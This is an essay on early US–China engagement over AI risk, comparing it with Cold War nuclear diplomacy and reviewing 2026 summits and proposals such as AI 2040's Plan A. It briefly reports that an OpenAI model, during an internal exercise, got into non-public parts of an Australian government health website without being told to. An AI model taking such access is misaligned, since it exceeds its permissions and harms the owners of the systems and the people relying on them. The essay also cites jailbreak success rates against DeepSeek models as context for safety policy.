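Several advocates cite permissive action links, the electronic locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the right code. After American engineers developed them, Washington had an interest in the Soviets having something similar, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws two lessons from the case. A country may want its competitor to be safer in order to protect itself, and experts who have already worked together can cooperate more easily later. The second lesson supports starting early, even before there is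 anything to agree on. RAND also warns that safety assistance must not help China advance its AI.

Christina Knight and Scott Singer use the same Cold War example in their April 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, *America and China Can Make AI Safer*. The article proposes a narrow conversation about global AI risks, kept apart from the ups and downs of the wider relationship. The two countries would compare how they organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. They would also discuss how to study in the laboratory whether AI helps people make dangerous substances, and how to build filters and usage limits around a finished model. They would withhold their testers' specific tactics and any safeguard that requires access to a model's inner workings. Knight and Singer say that none of this means slowing innovation.

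They consider talks urgent because Chinese models that anyone can use have weak safeguards. They cite US government research on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in which standard methods of bypassing safety controls produced harmful responses 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. A criminal in any country could use such a model. This reason for talks applies however long the American lead lasts, and would apply even if China were ahead.

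They also cite the case of He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had secretly edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, Beijing punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of inheritable genes, and brought its rules closer to foreign standards, at least on paper. The case suggests that Beijing will sometimes adopt safety norms that others urge on it. But Beijing acted after a scandal, so the case is weaker evidence that it would agree to such norms in advance.

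The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced treaties in 1972 and 1979, are a weaker precedent for starting early. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, published in May 2024 just after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva, notes that serious negotiation began only when the Soviet Union had come close to parity. It calls "absurd" the idea that either country would hold back its own AI before progress has obviously levelled off, but sees some value in talking about mutual transparency. It also suggests a modest offer from the leading side, in which the West would give Beijing high-level scientific exchanges and previews of commercial AI, and Beijing would more or less tolerate export controls. The suggestion follows a discussion of the failed 1960 summit, where, according to the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart, President Dwight Eisenhower's public display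 of American spying humiliated a Soviet leader who had been ready for better relations.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) tries to explain why China should not wait as the Soviets did. He likens the present to August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. He wrote in June 2026, soon after the American company Anthropic built Mythos, a model that could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. In his view, Beijing had reason to fear an American cyberattack it could not match, and might respond by asserting control over the Taiwan Strait and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. He wants a détente built on AI arms control, including a joint effort to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading.

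Ferguson comes closer than the others to using the years of the American nuclear monopoly as a guide, but he takes his model of an agreement from the 1970s. He accepts that the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up, yet argues that China needs to talk now "precisely because it is behind". He thinks the cases differ because Truman's government showed restraint and the current US government shows much less. That gives Beijing reason to be afraid, but a frightened government could also decide to build faster before it negotiates, as Stalin's did. Ferguson also advises Washington to restrain itself so that China does not lash out, which is closer to Stimson's advice than what he tells Beijing.

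Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, makes more modest use of the nuclear past. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, January 2026), he calls for sustained, senior-level talks between the governments, which he thinks unofficial talks cannot replace. He worries about terrorists using AI, military systems that set off a conflict by accident, and AI that pursues aims its makers never intended. He also urges haste because a single joint sentence on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, and agreement on anything harder will need an early start.

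Sullivan sees "some merit" in the comparison with arms control, but he lists five differences. Three are the familiar ones about verification, civilian uses and private companies. The fourth is that the dangers come from terrorists and from AI itself as well as from states. The fifth is that nobody knows how far or how fast AI will develop, whereas nuclear negotiators broadly knew what the weapons could do. He concludes that AI diplomacy will need its own methods, and the main lesson he takes from the Cold War is that such methods take years to devise.

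Other writers cite the same history more briefly. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points to arms control treaties, non-proliferation and the emergency hotlines between Washington and Moscow. It also suggests that Washington could offer reassurance that it does not mean to destabilise the Chinese leadership's authority. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) relies on the general point that rivals have contained nuclear and cyber threats before.

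Opponents read the record differently. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that arms control can limit. It expects Chinese officials to evade any rules, as it says Germany did after the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. Neither the institute's cases of cheating nor the advocates' cases of mutual gain are a fair sample, and they provide little evidence about approaching a rival before it has the technology.

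### Plan A and the revival of the Baruch Plan

The most ambitious diplomatic proposal is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo published in July 2026. In its detailed scenario, Plan A, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. The forecasters recommend Plan A but do not predict that it will happen. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they want a deal between all the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

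Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the bargain in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. After a series of alarming advances in the late 2020s, Washington wants to slow its companies but fears that China would then overtake them. The president therefore proposes that the two countries regulate AI together, in three steps:

1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and only a few factories make.
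2. They trace the chips that already exist, using sales records and the huge power demands of large data centres.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other is doing.

The forecasters estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. Meanwhile, both countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI abilities, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts while researchers worked on making more powerful AI safe.

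Alexander says the deal has to be "trustless", so that each side benefits even if it expects the other to cheat as much as it can. Plan A therefore relies on inspection rather than on the premise that early talks build trust. That makes it vulnerable to the transparency–security trade-off, which it would address with monitoring equipment that Alexander thinks would take one or two years to develop.

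The forecasters expect China to accept because it shares the fear of uncontrolled AI and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States would be offering to give up its lead. Stimson offered much less, since a halt in 1945 would have left the United States as the only country that had built a bomb. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Washington is most likely to refuse the concessions that would attract Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for explaining in detail how governments would see each other's computing power but including no procedures for making decisions. Two governments could have excellent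 information and still deadlock over when to raise the ceiling.

Kokotajlo does not think the plan is likely. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising Luisa Rodriguez's interview with him, report that the plan's authors put the chance of something like it at 5–20%, and that Kokotajlo gave roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happened. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects this to slow China as well, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. It would also help with the commitment problem, because Beijing would find a slowdown it could already see easier to believe than a promise.

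Plan A cites later arms control mostly as a warning. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026 after Russia's war in Ukraine had undermined it. By Alexander's count, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. He concludes that an AI deal must achieve its purpose within a decade or two, before it collapses.

Kokotajlo's favourite comparison is with the American and Soviet staffs who planned the war against Germany in the 1940s. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials in the same constant contact, and acknowledges that the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project at the time. The example shows that governments that deeply distrust each other can work together closely against a common enemy. It also shows the limits of such cooperation, because Roosevelt and Churchill kept the bomb out of it, which Bohr wanted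 to change.

A smaller campaign, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, is named after the plan Truman proposed to the United Nations in 1946. On the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, Guerreschi writes that the coalition hopes to persuade about a dozen people who could convince President Donald Trump to lead a global AI treaty with China. The coalition admires the scale of Truman's plan, while Kissinger and Allison cite it as a failure. The plan is a poor guide to what Bohr and Stimson proposed, because they wanted to approach Moscow privately before any public scheme.

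### Calls that rest on the danger itself

Some advocates hardly need a precedent, because they think the shared danger is reason enough to talk. In June 2023, four months before Kissinger and Allison, the journalist Robert Wright urged the United States to stop sliding into a second Cold War and to draw China into an international effort to guide AI. In *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution*, Wright (2023) says that AI could destabilise societies within a few years even if the most catastrophic predictions are wrong. His historical reference is the diplomat George Kennan's 1947 article advocating containment of the Soviet Union, which he uses to show how large a policy change he wants, though he wants it to be towards engagement.

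Sebastian Mallaby argued for working with Beijing in *The New York Times* in April 2026. *Op-Ed: For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* (2026) summarises his view that the race is already a dead heat and that export controls have failed to stop China's advance. Ferguson wanted talks for the opposite reason, that China was behind. They disagree about whether the United States leads, which is central to the comparison with 1945, but recommend much the same policy, so the case for talks does not depend on the lead alone. The lead may matter much more to what the United States could expect to gain from them.

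*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a conditional treaty, which the two countries would negotiate now but which would limit AI development only when a serious threat, such as loss of control, came close. Negotiators would not have to predict when dangerous AI will arrive. But they would have to agree on what counts as close, and a government that was ahead at that point would have a strong reason to dispute that the threat was close.

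American research institutes also called for talks soon in 2026, but their proposals were mostly narrower. Before Trump and Xi met in Beijing that May, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) recommended talks on military AI to prevent accidents, without unrealistic limits on innovation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wanted the two sides to share testing practices, and wanted the American government to consult AI companies so that nobody gave away secrets by mistake. By September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) went further, proposing shared AI research and a discussion of slowing the most advanced work.

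### Chinese responses to the nuclear comparison

Chinese experts tend to see AI as a source of economic growth, "more nuclear power than nuclear weapon", according to *MAD problem*, a May 2026 article in *The Economist*. If Beijing's leaders agree, they would see more to lose in an American offer of mutual restraint than people who think of AI as a weapon do. The same experts can also take the dangers seriously. Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, told an audience at the US Capitol that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". He and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has said that AI poses a greater existential risk than nuclear weapons. Yao is comparing the dangers, which does not commit him to Cold War diplomacy as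 a model.

A proposal from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy is organized around three categories of risk from the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment: misuse by people outside government, malfunctions, and effects on society as a whole. The center would start with misuse, especially cyberattacks and biological weapons, because it sees the clearest chance of early cooperation there. Knight and Singer suggest a similar first topic.

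Bringing up the Cold War may also do diplomatic harm. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American who had met Communist Party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists in Beijing recalls telling one of them that Washington and Moscow took more than ten years after the 1962 Cuban missile crisis to start coordinating on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". The Chinese participants complained about export controls and other restrictions, then asked to move the conversation from competition to "managed risk". One exchange cannot establish what Beijing thinks, but any comparison with 1945 casts China as the Soviet Union, so an American envoy who wanted to follow Stimson's advice might do better to avoid the comparison.

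## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI so far, and was it early?

Washington and Beijing began talking about AI before most of these proposals appeared. In November 2023, a month after Kissinger and Allison suggested it, Biden and Xi discussed AI near San Francisco and agreed that their governments should hold talks on its risks. The two governments have since met in Geneva, taken a common position on nuclear weapons, created a standing dialogue and promised to warn each other of serious AI incidents. None of these commitments requires either country to stop or slow AI development.

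### Geneva and the sentence on nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held government-to-government (Track 1) talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. In separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. No second round followed while Biden was president.

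Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan says this statement took more than a year to negotiate. Washington conceded little, because the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already made human control American policy. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so either country could still use AI to detect an attack or recommend a response. It also provides no way to check compliance.

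Even so, the Lima statement is the best example so far of what advocates of early engagement hope for. The two leaders agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and they did so before either military was known to depend on AI for it. They may have agreed only because neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine anyway.

### The Beijing and Washington summits of 2026

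Official interest revived in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic built Mythos. In May, Trump made the first visit to Beijing by an American president since 2017, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Two days after the fact sheet came out, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) gives no date or agenda for the dialogue.

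By July the two sides were planning to meet in September. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the meeting as the first such dialogue under Trump. The risks of the most advanced models and the protection of intellectual property were to top the agenda, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that Beijing, which had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, was gaining the upper hand. Stimson had counted on American strength to make Moscow take an offer seriously. If Chinese officials share the commentators' view, they will read the American offer as weakness and may be less willing to give anything in return.

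Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the preparations. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported that their teams discussed a communication channel for AI in New York on 20 September. The discussion took place during what China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called consultations on economic and trade issues. Diplomats and security officials had handled the Geneva talks. Putting AI on the trade agenda gave it a regular place at summits but also tied it to disputes over tariffs and chips. Knight and Singer had wanted to keep AI risks separate from such disputes.

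Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Beijing published its own list, which appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two AI passages together, and they differ in a few places:

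| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

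Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list includes no such agreement. Trump uses the term for AI in general, so the White House's use of it does not mean that Beijing has agreed to negotiate about superintelligence as researchers use the word.

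The dates differ only slightly, though a session in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that the two governments counted their September talks as the first.

Washington and Beijing have both committed to exchange views and set up a channel. The two AI passages do not name a particular danger, limit any activity or provide for inspection. This is a modest risk dialogue, meaning talks about dangers, incidents and limits that do not require either side to share how it builds the technology. Bohr also wanted a first conversation that disclosed very little, but he meant it to lead to international control. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*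 (2026).

Both sides were deeply suspicious before the summit. Trump had dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China in the AI race, according to ChinaTechNews. The Chinese leadership and Chinese-backed media had dismissed warnings by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as fearmongering to help the United States.

The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. According to the Chinese list, the leaders recalled that their countries had fought side by side in the Second World War, a memory Beijing can accept more easily than a comparison with Stalin's Soviet Union.

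### What would trigger an alert

Bessent described the incident channel most fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said each government would be able to alert the other directly to a serious incident, and the dialogue would help prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Testing practices are the most specific item either government has mentioned. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary did not list them.

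As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or how the side receiving a warning should respond. The same EconoTimes article cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

The September texts leave open whether Washington should tell Beijing about an incident like the one in June 2026. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. China had no direct stake in the incident, but a Chinese official might reasonably want to know that American models can do this without being told to.

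Washington would also have to learn of an incident from the company involved before it could warn Beijing. A warning would reveal what a model could do and that its makers had lost control of it. This is a small version of the transparency–security trade-off, and each government will be tempted not to disclose the incidents its rival would most want to know about.

### The Shenzhen meeting

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The American and Chinese accounts of what the leaders agreed differ more than they did in September.

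The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and called this very important. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying broadly that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and more narrowly that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Most battlefield uses of AI, such as a drone choosing a target, could be covered by the broad version but not the narrow one.

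The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. That is compatible with what Bessent described, but much less specific. If Beijing confirms Bessent's version, the agreement will go well beyond the 2024 Lima statement, which both governments put on record but which covered only nuclear weapons. For now, the evidence for the broader agreement is one American official's account.

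Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The headline of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes this sound more like a deal than it was. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that on the same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain the technology. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also contrasted the two leaders' approaches.

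A government can reject worldwide rules and still make a narrow bargain with one rival, so Trump's positions are not strictly contradictory. Stimson also preferred a private approach to the Soviet Union over a large conference. Bessent said on CNBC that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. So far Washington has offered China talks, warnings and perhaps some testing methods, but nothing like the halt in bomb production that Stimson proposed.

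Trump also told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Patell and Guest's worry about type shift applies here, because an understanding that depends on two leaders may not last once either leaves office.

It is unclear whether the two governments held a formal session of the dialogue in November. Neither had announced a date for one by 17 November, and neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention a separate session. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. That would make it harder to tell whether the dialogue has become a working body with staff and an agenda. As of 21 November, Reuters still expected Trump and Xi to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, and they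 had yet to settle tariff cuts and the trade truce.

### Was this early?

The US–China talks came too late to meet two of the three conditions for early engagement. Companies had deployed AI widely by 2024, and both militaries had plans for it well before that. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to analyse drone video with AI, and China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon.

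The remaining question is how close AI is to maturity, and forecasters disagree enormously about this. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 sharply shortened the group's forecasts. All its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development greatly. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

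*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives much later dates. The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

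The two milestones differ. "Every" occupation allows no exceptions, so a few difficult ones could delay the date. But beating top experts at virtually all tasks is also very demanding, so the difference in wording probably cannot explain a gap of about twenty years. Some of the gap may come from timing, because the institute's panel answered in April and May, about half a year before the AI Futures Project's update. Some surely comes from whom each group asked, since the AI Futures Project is a small team known for expecting rapid progress, while the institute surveyed a wider panel.

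If the AI Futures Project is right, the September agreement came three to fifteen months before AI could take over AI research. The timing would be close to that of 1944, when Bohr met Roosevelt just under eleven months before the first bomb test. But the two governments would have very little time left. If they took as long over each new sentence as they did over the nuclear one, they could agree on about one more by the end of 2027.

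If the superforecasters' median is right, the talks began 21 years ahead. Negotiating over the bomb that early would have meant starting in 1924, eight years before physicists discovered the neutron, when diplomats could not have known what they were trying to control. With 21 years, today's governments would have plenty of time to build channels and learn each other's habits, but would run a high risk of writing rules for the wrong technology, as the governments that banned gas projectiles did.

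Both forecasts are about what AI can do, not when it will become decisive by giving its first holder a large military or political advantage. A country whose AI outperformed its best researchers would still have to turn faster research into better weapons, defences or intelligence before its rival caught up.

### Why AI has no first bomb test

In 1945 everyone involved knew that a test in the New Mexico desert would show whether the bomb worked, and the American leaders at Potsdam knew the result within a day. The Soviet test of 1949 ended the American monopoly just as clearly. Historians can therefore say how long before or after the 1945 test each proposal came, and there is little argument that Bohr was early and that Stimson wrote after the weapon had been used.

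AI improves unevenly and in many small steps. A model may be better than nearly all experts at finding flaws in software and still be unreliable at ordinary office work. Its power also depends on what people connect it to, and developers often find ways to get much more out of a model after training. A company can use a new model internally for months before outsiders hear of it. Even a government with full access might not recognise when its AI became decisive, because that depends on how well its rival could respond.

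Someone judging whether the September 2026 agreement was early could therefore choose any of several markers:

| Possible marker of maturity | When | September 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both militaries plan to use AI | By 2019 | At least seven years late |
| AI can find and exploit flaws in widely used software | Spring 2026 | Months late |
| AI can replace the best AI researchers | Probably 2027, according to the AI Futures Project | Three to fifteen months early |
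| AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 or 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's medians | More than twenty years early |

Ferguson's comparison of the present with the years after August 1945 comes closest to treating Mythos as the equivalent of the 1945 atomic test. An advocate who wants to cite Bohr has to choose a later marker and explain why it matters most. The choice also affects policy, because it determines how much time the advocate thinks is left for early engagement.

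The lack of a clear test also makes it easy to delay. A government that doesn't want limits can say at first that it is too soon to know what AI will do, and later that its companies and armed forces depend on AI too much to accept limits. Washington and Beijing could partly make up for the missing test by agreeing on a set of measurements, so that both would recognise a dangerous ability in a model. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described could be a start, although each government would have to decide how many of its results to share.

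## What did Stalin already know, and would he have bargained?

What Stalin knew and what he wanted both count against using 1944 and 1945 as evidence for early engagement. His spies had told him about the bomb long before Truman mentioned a new weapon at Potsdam. He also wanted his own bomb, and historians who have studied the Soviet side doubt that any offer would have changed his mind. If both objections hold in full, an early approach would have given Stalin no new information and would not have persuaded him to forgo a bomb.

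### What the spies delivered

The first important leak came from Britain. In July 1941 the MAUD committee, a group of physicists advising the British government, reported that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb and that making one might take two or three years. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent and private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary that September. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) points out that the Soviets had these findings about as early as American scientists did.

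Moscow did nothing with the material from its British agents for almost a year. The historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), gives two reasons in a 2018 interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation (*David Holloway's Interview*). The German army was advancing on the capital, and a weapon that might be ready in three years could not help stop it. Lavrentiy Beria, head of the secret police, also thought the material was so good that it might be a trap.

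More reports followed from agents inside the British and American projects. Most of the dates below come from Ord. Historians are unsure who sent some of the reports.

| Date | Agent | What Moscow learned |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | John Cairncross | British physicists thought a bomb was feasible |
| Early 1942 | Several | Britain, the United States and Germany were all working on one |
| March 1943 | Possibly Klaus Fuchs | A reactor could make plutonium, which could fuel a bomb |
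| October 1944 | Theodore Hall | How the implosion bomb worked and how to purify plutonium |
| February 1945 | Possibly Donald Maclean | Britain and the United States were cornering the world's uranium |
| June to October 1945 | Klaus Fuchs | The detailed design of the plutonium bomb |

Fuchs, a German physicist on the British team, worked at Los Alamos from August 1944, and Hall was an American physicist there. Both described implosion to the Soviets, the method of squeezing plutonium with ordinary explosives until it detonates. Plutonium atoms split spontaneously so often that a simpler bomb would blow itself apart too early. The Soviets had no plutonium to test and did not know about this problem until Fuchs's reports arrived. Their first bomb followed the design of the Nagasaki bomb.

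According to Ord, historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's book, says they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, which puts the saving at roughly one to three years. On either estimate, the American monopoly would have ended soon even without spying. In 1941 Soviet physicists calculated on their own that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, finds that shortages of uranium and industrial capacity slowed them more than the physics did. In 1945 a Soviet mission found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, thought this alone saved a year in building the first reactor.

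The United States also published a good deal itself. On 12 August 1945, three days after Nagasaki, it released the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted a clear line between what its scientists could discuss and what they had to keep secret. The report covered reactors, plutonium and the separation of uranium, but left out implosion.

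Zaidi and Dafoe call the Smyth Report especially helpful to the Soviets, whose secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian. Ord thinks it contained little that was new to them and mainly confirmed what their spies had sent. His one exception is reactor poisoning, in which a by-product absorbs neutrons and stops the reaction. The first edition had a sentence about this that the second left out, and Soviet readers who compared the two realised that the problem was important.

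These views can be reconciled, because the Smyth Report may have added little to what Kurchatov knew but much more to what his workforce knew. He could not show the stolen documents to most of his colleagues, many of whom assumed that his hints came from another Soviet team. The report was a printed book that could go to every engineer on the project.

In November 1945 the Soviet physicist Iakov Terletskii visited Bohr in Copenhagen with a list of questions, and Beria sent Stalin a report on the answers. Pavel Sudoplatov, a former KGB officer, later alleged that Bohr had knowingly passed secrets to Moscow. Holloway rejects this in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994), concluding that Bohr told Terletskii nothing that went beyond the Smyth Report.

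### What an official approach could still have told him

By the autumn of 1945 Stalin had already stolen most of the science that Bush and Conant had wanted to exchange. His programme was short of uranium and of experience in running large plants. Soviet engineers had to shut their first plutonium reactor for a year, and they produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. American industrial help would have helped them a great deal, but nobody wanted to offer it, and Truman had told his cabinet that he would not give it. The case for engaging a rival early by offering knowledge therefore gets little support from 1945.

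Bohr and Stimson cared more about trust, and an approach to Stalin could still have helped build it despite the spying. An agent could tell Stalin that the bomb existed, but not that Roosevelt or Truman was willing to discuss it with him. Following the Interim Committee's recommendation of June 1945 would also have meant telling him that the United States expected to use the bomb on Japan, which may have been news to him. Carnegie Quarterly says Fuchs had reported this plan, but Holloway said in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that Stalin knew of it, and he believes Hiroshima came as a shock. Stalin moved up his own attack on Japan by two days because he feared the war would end without him.

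In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway explains that Stalin thought Japan was about to lose anyway, so he saw the bombing as unnecessary and meant to intimidate the Soviet Union. He might have thought so even with advance notice, but he would have found it harder to see the bombing as a trick if Truman had told him about it in July and proposed talks.

Stalin's spying may even have made his allies' silence more damaging, because he could see what they were hiding. His agents told him about the effort to gain control of uranium supplies. Soviet intelligence also knew that American troops had removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany due to pass to Soviet control. When Soviet officials openly asked for a kilogram of purified uranium under Lend-Lease, the American wartime aid programme, the Americans deliberately sent impure uranium. Holloway thinks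 that telling Stalin "what he already knew" might have lessened the bomb's "poisonous legacy" for US–Soviet relations.

According to an account of wartime atomic relations from Hillsdale College, Roosevelt knew that Stalin had intelligence on the bomb, but feared that telling him about it and then refusing to give details would make him more suspicious. Holloway similarly worries that Stalin might have asked for details, been refused, and taken the whole conversation as a threat. Bohr's plan for a first conversation that disclosed very little was open to this objection unless the Americans also said what they were prepared to do next.

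It is also unclear how much the secrecy offended Stalin. Radchenko argues in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?* that in August 1945 Stalin still regarded Truman as a partner in managing the postwar world. By then Stalin had known about the secret for nearly four years. He was hiding a bomb project of his own and spying on his allies, so he may have expected them to hide theirs. The secrecy probably did some harm, but Stalin's behaviour suggests that the unannounced use of the bomb and the American pressure that followed did more.

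### The Soviet programme before and after Hiroshima

In the spring of 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear physics. He guessed that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Moscow was also receiving reports of German research. On 28 September 1942, during the Battle of Stalingrad, Stalin signed a directive to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. Kurchatov reluctantly took charge early in 1943, doubting that the work could help win the war. According to Ord, the programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff that year.

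The Soviet atomic programme was still small when Bohr tried to persuade Churchill and Roosevelt. On 29 September 1944, within two weeks of the Hyde Park agreement, Kurchatov wrote to Beria about the "colossal development" of the work abroad and complained that the Soviet situation "remains completely unsatisfactory". In December Stalin put Beria in charge of the programme. Radchenko takes this as a sign that Stalin was determined not to let the United States get too far ahead. But in May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, and Holloway estimates that the whole programme then employed no more than about 1,000 people. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 at its peak.

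After Hiroshima, Stalin greatly expanded the Soviet bomb project, even though the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, he created a Special Committee under Beria to build the bomb as quickly as possible, and a new directorate to manage the plants. "Ask for whatever you like," he told Kurchatov. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, including about 200,000 who mined uranium in Eastern Europe, and it relied heavily on prison labour.

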